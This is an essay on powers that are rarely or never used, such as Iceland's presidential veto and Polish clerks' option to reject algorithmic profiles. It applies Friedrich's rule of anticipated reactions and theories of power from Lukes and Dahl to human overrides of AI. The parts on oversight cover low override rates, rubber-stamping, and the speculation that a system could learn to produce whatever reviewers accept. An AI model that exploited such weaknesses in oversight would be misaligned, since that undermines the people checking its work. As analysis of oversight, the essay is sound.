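# Unexercised power and the rule of anticipated reactions, from political vetoes to human overrides of AI

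## Powers that are seldom or never used

Some powers shape decisions even though their holders rarely use them. A head of state may have the right to refuse a bill and yet sign every one for decades. Political scientists have long argued about how much such a power matters and how anyone could tell. The same questions now arise about artificial intelligence, because governments that hand decisions to software usually keep a person who can overrule it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, calls human oversight a centrepiece of global efforts to regulate such software. In several of the best-documented cases, the person almost never overrules the software.

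Iceland's presidents went almost sixty years without using their power to refuse a bill. Article 26 of the 1944 constitution (Constitute Project, *Iceland 1944 (rev. 1999)*) sends every bill passed by the parliament, the Althingi, to the president for confirmation. If the president refuses, the bill goes to a referendum. On 2 June 2004, Ólafur Ragnar Grímsson rejected a media law that the Althingi had passed eight days earlier by 32 votes to 24, with six abstentions. Mer, Helgason and Levy (2004), in *Presidential election in Iceland 26th June 2004*, report that he was the first president to use the power and that his refusal came as a shock to the country. The governing majority withdrew the law rather than hold the referendum.

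Counting refusals in May 2004 would have put the power of Iceland's president at zero. Theorists call this the exercise fallacy, the mistake of equating having a power with using it. In another example, Ireland's president holds two powers that no president has ever exercised, according to RTÉ's *The potentially key presidential powers that have never been used*.

The machine example comes from Polish job centres, which had to profile unemployed people with a computerised tool between 2014 and 2019. A counsellor interviewed the person and picked answers from a list, and the software added up points. In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska analysed the scoring rules, which a campaign group, the Panoptykon Foundation, had obtained by winning a court case against the labour ministry. Each answer to the 24 questions carried between 0 and 8 points, and being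 a woman added one point. A total above 22 put a person in the second of three profiles, and a total above 59 put them in the third, which in practice shut people out of most forms of help.

The ministry at first intended the tool to advise clerks, who could accept or refuse each profile. Clerks refused just under 1 in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, gives a more exact acceptance rate of 99.4%. The two figures probably share one origin, since Jędrzej Niklas, who wrote the AlgorithmWatch article, also co-wrote the 2015 report that Delobelle and colleagues cite. They therefore describe the scheme's early days, and the rate may have changed before the government scrapped the tool in 2019.

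The Polish tool is relevant to human overrides of AI because the clerk who received its output had a formal right to refuse it, but also had other cases waiting. The tool itself simply added up points on a scorecard. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found little or nothing in it that resembled machine learning, and few people in 2026 would call it AI.

### The terms

Power over a decision is the ability to change its outcome. A veto is the power to block a decision that someone else has made or wants to make. Some vetoes are final, but a veto by Iceland's president only refers the question to the voters.

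The holder is the person or body that has the power to block, reverse or overrule a decision, and the proposer is the person, body or system that makes the decision. In Iceland the president is the holder and the Althingi is the proposer. In Poland the clerk is the holder and the proposer is the profiling tool, which applies scoring rules that officials wrote.

A person overrides an AI system by rejecting, reversing or stopping what it recommends or does. The override rate is the share of the system's outputs that people override, so an acceptance rate of 99.4% means an override rate of 0.6%. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and decides how people may override it. The system used by Polish clerks in effect had two deployers. The ministry built the step at which clerks could override the system, and the managers of the local job centres decided how welcome an override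 would be.

### Three explanations for the same low number

Suppose that all anyone knows is the 0.6%. Quite different stories would produce it.

A power may go unused because decisions already reflect its holder's wishes. Icelandic ministers could have drafted their bills with the president in mind and dropped any the president would not sign. Something loosely similar may have happened in Poland, where civil servants from the employment service and the ministry wrote most of the profiling questionnaire, and a statistician revised it only slightly. The points therefore reflected the civil servants' ideas about who is employable. Counsellors also entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions, so a counsellor who wanted a particular profile for someone could favour the answers that produced it and then accept the result. How often this happened is unknown, but AlgorithmWatch reports that staff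 sometimes adjusted decisions to what the unemployed person expected. Adjustments made through the interview answers would not be counted as overrides.

A second possibility is that the holder of the power agrees with the decisions. Icelandic presidents may have agreed with the bills they signed, in which case they got what they wanted by what theorists of power call luck. In Poland, about two thirds of people were assigned to the second, middle profile, so a clerk who would have put most people there anyway would seldom have had reason to object. But 44% of local job centres told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Those answers make near-perfect agreement seem less likely, though they do not rule it out, because a clerk can think a category is correct but pointless.

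A power may also go unused because its holder has stopped examining the cases. A president can come to sign bills as a formality, and a clerk can accept profiles without reading them. AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason Polish staff so rarely rejected profiles. If this goes on long enough, the power may lapse, meaning that it still exists on paper but nobody expects anyone to use it.

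Some of the Polish evidence fits none of these explanations well. Delobelle and colleagues, drawing on later Polish research, report that counsellors accepted profiles even when they knew them to be wrong. The system recorded each refusal, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. In some places, local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions.

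One way to test whether an unused power has influence is to ask what would change if it disappeared. If Icelandic ministers trimmed their bills for fear of a refusal, abolishing the veto would let them stop. If presidents merely agreed with the bills, or had stopped reading them, abolition would at first change nothing. The Polish questionnaire shows that officials' wishes can be built into a decision without the veto having put them there. Civil servants wrote their own views into the scoring as its authors, so removing the clerk's option to refuse would have left the scoring unchanged. Even an accurate count of refusals cannot distinguish these cases.

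### A recommendation, an automated decision, an agent

What an override rate measures depends on how the holder comes into the decision, and AI systems bring people in at three different places.

Like the Polish system, Spain's VioGén makes a recommendation that an official may reject before it takes effect. Police officers ask a woman who has reported domestic violence a series of questions, and the software rates her risk of further abuse from none to extreme. Officers may raise the rating by hand. They kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Ten years later, officials gave reporters the same figure, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either officers' habits barely changed in that decade or the officials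 were repeating an old number.

A judicial review covered 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, and the software had rated 55 of those women at negligible or low risk. The ratings were badly wrong for those 55, but this does not show that officers had stopped examining cases themselves, since an officer can examine a case, agree with the software and make the same mistake. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, as The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports.

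Child welfare workers do not always defer to algorithmic risk scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they departed from a score, they said the algorithm relied too heavily on historical data and on particular risk factors. A single override rate for such an office would average together cases in which caseworkers considered the score and cases in which they disregarded it.

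In the second setting, the system decides, the decision takes effect, and a person steps in only afterwards, usually because someone has appealed. European data protection law treats human intervention as a safeguard against fully automated decisions. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) describes this intervention as the work of a person with the competence and authority to change the output. The override rate here is the share of decisions that people appeal multiplied by the share of appeals that succeed. In a hypothetical case where people appeal 2% of decisions and reviewers reverse half of those, the override rate is only 1%. The Polish scheme lacked this second check because its rules gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's decision or demand that a person review it.

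Schemes can shift from the first setting towards the second without anyone changing the rules. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume. That left recipients to object. Some scholars call it "quasi-automation" when a person nominally decides but in practice follows the machine. EDPS says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it ran on its own.

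The third setting is an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps while a person can stop it. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve a single command or a whole plan. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts for commands but reject 39% of the plans. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it is an interested party. Still, someone who saw only the permission prompts would greatly underestimate how often users say no.

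An AI agent's user can also stop approving each step but remain ready to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and that more experienced users give it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* stresses that experienced users also interrupt more often, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. Users who approve fewer steps may therefore still be monitoring the agent.

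### Two questions

Citing a low override rate conflates whether the holder has the power to override with whether that power changes what the proposer does. Each question needs its own evidence.

For the Polish clerks, even the first question is hard to answer. They had a button, but they also had heavy workloads, little training, no clear guidelines on when to refuse and, in some offices, a manager who forbade refusals. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, adds that the rules made a person's category difficult to change. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the same tool, finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape whether frontline staff can oversee such a system. Much of the legal argument about oversight concerns this first question. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, for example, argues for continuous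 and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, and warns that oversight without such assessment could make things worse for the people affected.

The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. Only the first three bear on whether the holder has the power, because a president who has no wish to refuse a bill can still refuse it. *Althingi's Keeper* (Thorarensen and Óskarsdóttir, 2015) traces how the constitutional role of Iceland's president evolved during Grímsson's time in office. That change leaves some doubt about how much of the power he used in 2004 was available to his predecessors in practice.

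Whether a proposer anticipates refusal is harder to determine for AI than for politics. Members of a parliament know that the president can refuse a bill, so they can guess which bills would provoke a refusal and rewrite them first. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this pattern the rule of anticipated reactions. The Polish scorecard added the points in the same way whether or not the clerk was vigilant. More capable systems may differ, but a system trained on people's past approvals and refusals might learn to produce what people accept without predicting how the person now reviewing its output will react. The people in the organisation that deploys the system can anticipate reactions, so the answer may depend on whether "the proposer" means the software or the deployer.

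Clerks in the Polish job centres worried about how their supervisors would react, and local managers worried about how higher authorities would react. Both worries made an override less likely.

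## The argument that having power is not the same as using it

The claim that Iceland's president already had a veto in May 2004, before any president had used it, relies on the argument that having a power is different from using it. This argument is short and, in the abstract, hard to reject. Most of the disagreement is about what follows from it.

### Power as an ability

The first premise is that power is an ability. John Locke defined having power as being able to make or receive a change. In *Power*, the social theorist Steven Lukes (2005) adds being able to resist one. This addition matters for vetoes because most vetoes are meant to resist change.

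The second premise is that an ability can exist while nobody uses it. A sugar cube that never gets wet is still soluble, because calling it soluble means that it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. Similarly, a woman who speaks Polish does not lose her Polish when she falls asleep.

A power can therefore exist without being used, so it cannot consist in a record of its use. The record is still evidence of the power. Someone who watches a cube dissolve learns that it was already soluble, and anyone who watched Grímsson refuse the media law learned that an Icelandic president already had the power to refuse a bill.

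The comparison with sugar is limited because sugar cannot choose whether to dissolve. Lukes takes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny the idea that human powers are typically "two-way", meaning that a rational agent who has everything needed to exercise one may choose not to. Not all human powers are two-way, since a person who hears a language they know cannot help understanding it. A veto is, so the conditional has to include the choice. Iceland's president has the power if a bill would go to a referendum should the president choose to refuse it, however likely or unlikely that choice is.

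The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats abilities and dispositions as kinds of power, and discusses a proposal to reduce abilities to dispositions. The argument about unused powers does not depend on whether this reduction works, since both abilities and dispositions can exist without being exercised or manifested. The dispositional view is now handbook material, and Morriss and Pansardi (2024) list it first among the topics they cover in *Power*.

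### Two ways of misreading a power

In 1975, Kenny described two mistaken attempts to reduce powers to something else. David Hume reduced powers to their exercise when he called the distinction between the two, in Kenny's paraphrase, "wholly frivolous". René Descartes reduced powers to their vehicles, meaning whatever in a thing gives it a power, when he tried to identify all the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, the political theorist Peter Morriss called these mistakes the exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy.

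The exercise fallacy leads observers to underestimate power, while the vehicle fallacy usually leads them to overestimate it. Lukes illustrates the vehicle fallacy with the United States in Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where it had military superiority but still could not get its way. The vehicles of veto power include Article 26 of Iceland's constitution and the Polish clerk's option to refuse a profile. A government that answers worries about automated decisions by pointing to the clerk's option commits the vehicle fallacy, but a critic who concludes that clerks have no power because they hardly ever refuse a profile commits the exercise fallacy.

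Experts make these mistakes too. In the 1974 first edition of his book, Lukes defined power by saying that one party exercises it over another when it affects the other in a way that goes against the other's interests. In the second edition he called this a mistake. He now said that power can serve other people's interests, and that it is a capacity that "may never be, and never need to be, exercised". His old definition had treated a use of power as if it were power itself.

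The concession is a little awkward for Lukes, because his 1974 book attacked other political scientists for finding power only in visible decisions. He looked for less visible uses of power, but they were still uses. Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, agreed that the old concept was flawed and argued that admitting this undermined the rest of the book. In his view, Lukes could rescue his argument only by accepting that he was not using a concept of power at all. That sounds harsh but has some merit, because the book asks how the powerful secure the willing compliance of those they dominate, which is a question about what they bring about, while a theory of ability concerns what they could bring about.

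### The case for looking at use

Hume's doubt should be taken more seriously than the word "fallacy" suggests. Observers can see a president refuse a bill and the majority withdraw it, but they can't see the power that the president supposedly has between refusals. If a power never shows up in any event, it is unclear what we add by saying that it exists.

A related complaint is that powers explain nothing. Molière made fun of a doctor who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", which only means that it can put people to sleep. The sociologist Bruno Latour concluded that social science should abandon the notion of power.

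The doctor's answer doesn't explain why opium works, but it is useful to someone about to swallow some. Lukes, building on Morriss, defends the concept of power on similar grounds. People need to know in advance what others could do to them, and a statement about power sums up that knowledge. He cites political philosopher Brian Barry's remark that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. A briber wants to know who could block a bill next month, and last year's list of blocked bills is only a rough guide to that. Hume's doubt counts against treating a power as a hidden object, but much less against the conditional claim that if she refused, the bill would fail.

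The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), tried to quantify such conditionals. He observed that if he stood on a street corner and commanded all drivers to keep to the right, they would do as he said, but anyone would think him mad if he took the credit. A policeman who sends traffic left or right at a junction where most cars go straight ahead does have power over the drivers. Dahl therefore defined one actor's power over another as the extent to which the first can make the second do something they would not otherwise do.

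To measure the amount of power, Dahl compares two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that the second actor responds in a certain way if the first actor takes a particular action, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if the first actor does not. Suppose the Senate would vote to increase taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appealed for the increase on national television, and with probability 0.1 if he did not. Then M is 0.3. In another of his examples, a student, Jones, has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor does not change the chance, so M is zero and the professor has no power over Jones's reading by that means. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, and M is 0.98.

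The formula does not count how often the professor makes threats. In the Polish job centres, if a clerk's refusal always cancelled a profile and no profile was cancelled without one, p₁ would be 1, p₂ would be 0, and M would take its highest possible value, whether clerks refused half of all profiles or 0.6% of them. (Dahl confined power to relations among people, so the respondent here has to be the office that acts on the profile, not the software.) On this point, Dahl's measure does not commit the exercise fallacy.

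Dahl's formula is harder to apply to the two powers that no Irish president has ever exercised, because there are no cases from which to estimate p₁ and the figure must be a conjecture. A deeper problem comes from Dahl's requirement that the power holder act before the other side responds. Suppose a legislature drops nine out of ten bills the president dislikes before the president has done anything, and would drop the same share if the president made open threats. Both probabilities are 0.9, so M is zero and, by Dahl's rule, no power relation exists. Yet if the veto were abolished, the legislature might pass nearly all of those bills. To detect the president's power in this case, the formula would have to compare what the legislature does with and without the veto, rather than with and without a threat.

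Dahl later changed his definition of power. According to the political scientist David Baldwin in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl wrote in his 1957 article that the power holder's actions lead to a change in the other party's behaviour, but in the 1976 edition of his textbook he replaced actions with preferences. Dahl explained that he was responding to a book by his former student Jack Nagel, and that the new definition made it easier to account for anticipated reactions.

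### Did Dahl mistake the measurement for the thing?

Lukes thinks that Dahl and his allies did commit the exercise fallacy, by equating power with success in decision-making. His main example is *Who Governs?*, Dahl's 1961 study of the city of New Haven. For each decision, Dahl recorded whose proposals had won, whose had failed, and who had vetoed someone else's. He then ranked the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. Someone who could have blocked a project but never had to would score nothing by this method.

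Baldwin replies that the critics attacked a way of measuring power and thought they had refuted the concept itself. *Who Governs?* contains six operational measures, or rules for detecting influence in a particular set of data. The best-known early critique, by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz in 1962, dealt with only one of them and never cited the 1957 article. Baldwin had made the same point in *Misinterpreting Dahl on power* (2015). According to Baldwin, Lukes agreed that the 1957 concept is broad enough to cover the hidden forms of power he cares about, but answered that it is too broad to have guided the research in New Haven.

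Dahl's 1957 article gives Baldwin a good deal of support. In it, Dahl describes an attempt to rank 34 senators by their influence between 1946 and 1954. The formula required a record of what each senator had done before a vote, including the occasions when he had done nothing. No such record existed, so the researchers used the votes themselves. Dahl saw that a senator who took no position in advance, guessed how the majority would go and voted with it would rank at the top, though the Senate had power over him and he had none over it. He called this the problem of the chameleon. The article ends with a dialogue in which an "operationalist" proposes to drop the general concept of power and keep only the various measures. The "conceptual theoretician" ends the exchange by answering that without the concept nobody could say how the measures were defective. This dialogue makes it unlikely that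 Dahl confused the concept of power with its measures.

Still, this defence is incomplete. Lukes noticed that Dahl states his intuitive idea twice within a few pages. The first version says that the power holder "can get" the other to do something, which describes a capacity, while the second refers to "a successful attempt", which describes an event. The requirement that an action come first belongs to the second version, and Dahl lists it as a necessary condition of the power relation itself, before he discusses data. Baldwin also argues that the word "get" implies purpose, whereas Dahl says explicitly that M is independent of what the power holder intends. The verbal and formal definitions therefore differ. Dahl did not equate power with a count of victories, but his formal account of 1957 did require that power be used, and the 1976 revision suggests that he came to see this as a defect.

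### Ability and ableness

If power is an ability, we still need to specify the conditions under which its holder must be able to act. Morriss distinguishes ability, which is what a person can do across a range of normal circumstances, from ableness, which is what the person can do in their present circumstances. A strong swimmer in the middle of a desert has the ability to swim but lacks the ableness.

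Voting shows the same distinction. On a committee of five, a member can decide the outcome if her colleagues are divided two against two. If the other four agree, she cannot, though her vote and her rights have not changed. Lukes finds the terms "ableness" and "ability" artificial and speaks instead of context-bound and context-transcending ability, but he keeps the distinction. He infers from it that ableness is greatest when there are few obstacles in the way, while ability is greater the more obstacles the person could overcome.

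Suppose an official has the legal right to overrule a system that ranks benefit claims, but she has four minutes for each case and her screen shows the ranking without the data behind it. It is unclear whether she can overrule the system in practice.

Whether she has the power depends on what she is supposed to be able to do. She can reject any ranking with one click, so she has both the ability and the ableness to do that. If she would spot the wrong rankings given an hour and the full file, she also has the ability to correct the system, but she lacks the ableness this afternoon. She is like someone at a combination lock who can enter any number, including the right one, but can open the door only by luck.

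An untrained colleague, who would miss the errors even with an hour and the file, lacks the ability as well. The distinction has some practical use, because more time would help the first official but not the colleague.

The case is harder if every official in the building has had only four minutes for years. Ability means what someone can do in normal circumstances, and in that office the shortage of time is normal. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, illustrates the general point with fragile objects. People call a glass fragile because it breaks easily at the temperatures where they handle it, and a scientist would define fragility relative to temperature. The official's power also needs to be defined relative to conditions. She could correct the system under conditions that her employer could provide but does not. Calling that "a power to overrule" without naming the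 conditions would mislead most listeners, even if some choice of conditions would justify it.

Blame depends on this too. Lukes reports Morriss's view that people can escape responsibility for an outcome by showing that they had no power over it, much as an accused person can use an alibi. The official who approved a wrong ranking has such an excuse. Whoever set the four-minute limit probably does not, because Lukes counts people who can remedy others' powerlessness among the powerful.

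The Polish counsellors who knew that profiles were wrong but feared their supervisors too much to refuse them fit neither description. Whether their fear counts as a lack of power depends on how one treats the cost of using power. Baldwin thinks that writers on power badly neglect costs, and Lukes mentions the view that a person's power declines as the cost of using it rises. On that view, a counsellor whose manager punished refusals had less power than one whose manager welcomed them, even though both had the same button. Someone who prefers to keep power and cost apart can say that both counsellors had the power, but one would have suffered more for using it. Both accounts fit the same facts, but the second makes it easier to blame a counsellor who did not refuse.

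### Dowding's objections

The vehicle fallacy may be less of a fallacy than Morriss supposed. Dowding, a political scientist at the Australian National University, accepts the distinction between ability and ableness as important. But he denies that equating power with resources is a mistake, provided that one measures the resources relationally. His example is money, whose power depends on how it is distributed. At an auction, a bidder with 1,000 euros will get the painting if nobody else has more than 500, but will lose it to a determined rival who has 2,000. An observer can therefore judge her power almost entirely by comparing her money with everyone else's.

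The same reasoning applies to people who check machines. A reviewer who can examine 100 cases a day has firm control over a system that produces 120 and hardly any over one that produces 10,000, even though her legal right, training and working hours are the same in both jobs.

If resources matter only relative to what others hold, then what the others will do with theirs matters too. The bidder with 2,000 euros loses if two rivals with 1,500 each decide to buy the painting together. Dowding concludes that strategy belongs in the concept of power, and that Morriss's account leaves it out. He mentions research on American state supreme courts, which found that decisions go with the first voters more often when judges vote in order of seniority than when the order is reversed or random. Each judge has one vote under any of these rules, so counting the votes each judge holds would not reveal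 the difference.

Morriss could fairly reply that once Dowding has added what everybody else holds and how they are likely to respond, he has described what the person can do, which is an ability, and "resource" has become another name for it. To that extent, they disagree only about words. Dowding's argument is still useful as advice about where to look, since an inventory of one party's means, whether weapons or override buttons, is of little use until someone compares it with the means and probable moves of the others. None of this makes the exercise fallacy sound, because a bidder who could have bought a painting but stayed at home still had the money to buy it.

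### From a possible power to an actual one

The argument does establish that not using a power doesn't prove that someone lacks it. Nobody can conclude from the record alone that Ireland's president lacks the two powers that no president has exercised, or that the Polish clerks could not have refused more than 0.6% of profiles.

This argument shows only that unused power is possible, though people sometimes take it to show more. A sugar cube and a glass marble kept in dry jars have identical records, since neither has ever dissolved, but only the cube is soluble. Similarly, an unused veto can look the same whether it is real or has lapsed. If the possibility of unused power counted as evidence for it, every official who had never blocked anything could claim to be able to. Dahl's insistence on observable cases was partly a defence against such claims, and it remains reasonable.

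Lukes grants that any claim about a power nobody has yet used successfully is fallible, because it rests on conjectures about what would happen if things were different. Some conjectures are better supported than others. Another cube from the same box may have dissolved. An employer can slip files with known errors into an official's pile and see how many she catches in her four minutes. Grímsson's refusal in 2004 is good evidence about his position that year, but weaker evidence about that of a predecessor in 1950, who worked under the same article with different parties and expectations about the office.

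Even a power that certainly exists may have no effect while unused. The solubility of sugar, for example, does not change the jar that holds it. An unused veto can change a bill only if something connects the two, such as the drafters expecting a refusal.

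## The rule of anticipated reactions

In *Constitutional Government and Politics*, Friedrich (1937) introduced the rule of anticipated reactions to explain why influence is hard to observe. He thought most influence leaves no outward sign because people anticipate how the influential person will react and change what they do beforehand.

Friedrich's first example is a remark by Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked in private how much public opinion influenced British foreign policy, Crowe replied that it had forced the Foreign Office to change its policy only once, over Venezuela. (He probably meant the winter of 1902–03, when Britain joined Germany in an unpopular naval blockade of the country.) Crowe's answer implied that public opinion mattered very little. Friedrich objected that officials discussed almost daily how the public or Parliament would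 react to a move. They seldom had to back down because they usually guessed right.

The other example is the outbreak of war in 1914. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, hesitated to say whether Britain would fight. He believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced it was ready to join France and Russia against Germany, because the Liberal public would not accept it. Crowe bitterly opposed the delay, and the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was among those who later called it a major cause of the war. Friedrich calls the public's effect on Grey "influence of the most fatal sort", though the public had not asked him to hesitate.

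The second example is harder to check than the first. The cabinet never made the announcement, so nobody knows whether it would have had to resign. Friedrich relies on the general opinion of his day that it would. Grey may also have had other reasons to wait, such as the hope of mediating. But if he waited because he feared the public's reaction, that fear would have held him back even if it was mistaken.

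### At least one reversal

As Friedrich worded it, the rule applies only to a political setting with "one or more instances in which a previous decision or action is reversed". Whoever brought about the reversal probably has influence throughout that setting. An observer can therefore use a visible reversal to infer a much larger amount of influence that nobody saw. In his example, the reversal was over Venezuela, and he inferred influence in the daily discussions at the Foreign Office.

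Later writers often use the phrase for the mechanism alone. The sociologists Samuel and Zelditch (1986) state it as a law about compliance in their working paper *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*. If someone expects complying to bring a better outcome than refusing, they will comply without any demand, promise or threat. This version does not require anyone to have reversed anything.

The difference matters for powers that have never been used. The influence of Iceland's president can be inferred from the Althingi's reversal in 2004, when it withdrew its media law after Grímsson refused to sign it. In May 2004, before the refusal, there was no such reversal to infer it from, and there is still none for the two powers that no Irish president has exercised. Anyone who cites Friedrich to show that those two powers shape Irish politics is claiming more than his rule allows.

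Friedrich had good reason to ask for a reversal. It shows that the holder can overturn a decision and sometimes will, which gives proposers a reason to be careful next time. But a reversal also means that somebody failed to anticipate the reaction. If Crowe's colleagues had read the public correctly over Venezuela too, there would have been no reversal, and the rule would not have covered their office even though it had anticipated the public perfectly. The rule therefore misses some of the strongest cases of the influence it describes.

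The rule can also suggest influence where there is none. Polish clerks refused about 0.6% of profiles. Taken literally, the rule implies that they probably influenced the whole scheme. But Friedrich had in mind people who learn from being overruled, and the scorecard added up points in the same way whatever the clerks did.

A proposer can anticipate a reaction that has never happened, because expectations have several sources. Samuel and Zelditch list four: direct experience of the other party, reports from someone else, experience with similar people, and traditions that newcomers learn. Only direct experience requires the holder to have reacted to this proposer before. An Irish minister might be wary of an unused presidential power because of what a president did in another country, or because her legal advisers have always treated the power as real. The power would then have influence,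 but evidence of that influence would have to come from her advisers or her files, because there would be no reversal to cite.

### Four conditions

An anticipated reaction changes a decision only if the proposer believes that the holder of a power can react and might. She must also want to avoid the reaction, predict it well enough to know how, and be able to change her proposal. Any of these conditions can fail while the holder's formal power stays the same.

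A power does not restrain a proposer who thinks its holder will not use it. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes a hypothetical famous general who can ignore the president's instructions because he calculates that the president lacks the will or the popular support to use his constitutional powers. It also includes the real case of Indian protesters who sat down on railway tracks in defiance of the British. The British could physically enforce their orders, but the protesters knew that the British valued human life more than obedience.

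The holder of a power can restore others' belief in its threats by carrying one out. In 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who kept attacking the administration's Korean policy in public. Bachrach and Baratz call the dismissal an admission of defeat, since it meant that Truman had failed to get MacArthur to comply. They add that such a punishment can still make threats more credible to everyone else. Similarly, a veto comes too late to keep Congress from passing the current bill, but it may improve the next one.

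A proposer may believe in the holder's power and still predict the holder's reaction badly. A deaf man who can't hear a sentry shout "halt" does not know what he must do to avoid being shot. People can also make the opposite mistake and see a threat where there is none. Bachrach and Baratz suggest a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for people who grudgingly do what they think someone else wants, then find out that they misread that person or that no punishment was coming. If a minister drops a bill that the president would gladly have signed, the veto has changed what she did, but the president has gained nothing and may have lost a bill he wanted.

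Some proposers predict the reaction correctly and are not deterred by it. A president may threaten to campaign against a disloyal member of Congress who thinks the president's hostility will win him votes. Civil rights protesters who held sit-ins in the American South feared injury but cared more about their cause. In one of Bachrach and Baratz's examples, a man who wants to die but cannot kill himself walks towards an armed sentry and ignores the order to stop because he expects the sentry to shoot him.

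Experiencing a punishment can change how much people fear it. Bachrach and Baratz describe a child who loses a favourite toy as a punishment and discovers that life without it is bearable. The parents had more power over the child while the punishment was only a threat. Similarly, a government that expects defeat in a referendum to be a disaster, but gets through one without much damage, may worry less about the next defeat.

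The last condition is that the proposer has an alternative. If a court has ordered a government to pass a law in a particular form by the end of the month, the government may have to send the bill even if it is certain that the president will refuse it, so anticipating the refusal does not change what the government proposes.

Minding a reaction and being able to avoid it are matters of degree, so they can be weighed against each other. Samuel and Zelditch do this with subjective expected utility, which multiplies how much a person cares about an outcome by how likely the person thinks it is. Their formula includes rewards for complying as well as penalties for refusing. With the rewards left out, and applied to a veto, it says that a proposer changes a bill if

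q × L > c

Here q is the proposer's estimate of the probability of a refusal, L is how much she would lose from a refusal, and c is how much she would lose by changing the bill so that the president will sign it. If L is 100 and c is 10, she changes the bill whenever she puts the chance of a refusal above 10%. If she does not believe the president would veto the bill, q is zero. If she does not mind a refusal, L is zero, and if she cannot change the bill, c is effectively unlimited.

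The president's real intentions do not appear in this formula. A president who would sign anything still gets the bill changed if the minister believes there is a 20% chance of refusal, while a president determined to refuse gets no change if she puts the chance at 5%. Over time, refusals would correct the 5% estimate. Nothing corrects the 20% estimate, because a minister who holds it always changes the bill and never finds out that the president would have signed the original. Samuel and Zelditch point out more generally that expectations change only when behaviour contradicts them, and that people who act on their expectations tend to prevent the contradiction.

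### A cause that seems to come after its effect

Suppose a minister deletes a clause in March because the president might refuse to sign the bill in May, and in May the president signs it. A refusal can't have caused the deletion, because the president never refused, and any refusal would have come two months after the deletion.

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, took up this puzzle in *Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power* (1953). Simon treated power as a kind of causation, so he needed a cause that really existed, and he identified it as the minister's expectation. She already expects a refusal in March, and this leads her to delete the clause. Simon also argued that a one-way dependence distinguishes a cause from its effect, and that the order of events is not enough to tell them apart. The clause depends on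 what the minister thinks the president wants, but the president's wishes need not depend on the clause.

This removes the paradox, but it makes the evidence harder to get, because expectations are in people's heads. An observer who watches only bills and refusals learns least when the drafters' expectations are accurate, since there are then no refusals to see. The observer should learn more while expectations are still forming. Samuel and Zelditch assume that people make more open demands and threats when they do not yet know what the other side expects, and fewer once they do. If that is right, a newly elected president whose views nobody knows should cause more quarrels and refusals in the first year than later on, even if the president's views stay the same. A fall in refusals would then suggest that the drafters were learning, but it could also mean that the president was losing interest,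 so the observer would have to check whether the bills had changed too.

Counting successes is no more reliable as a measure of power than counting refusals. Bachrach and Baratz point out that an American president who sends Congress only bills that most members will like can get all of them enacted. That perfect record does not show that the president has power over Congress, and it may even show that Congress has power over the president. Dahl's chameleon senator likewise builds an impressive record by guessing how the majority will vote and voting with it.

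### From preferences to outcomes

Jack Nagel (1968), whose later book led Dahl to replace actions with preferences, tried to revise the definition of power to cover such cases. In *Some questions about the concept of power*, he objected that Dahl required the power holder to take some positive action and required a demonstrable connection between the two parties. These requirements excluded influence through anticipated reactions and through the manipulation of information. The economist John Harsanyi had extended Dahl's concept to include the costs of power, and Nagel proposed changing that version to allow directly for both kinds of influence.

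Nagel's *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975) offered a more general solution by defining power as a causal relation between what someone prefers and what happens. Under this definition, a person can have power over an outcome without doing anything, as long as the outcome would have been different if they had wanted something different.

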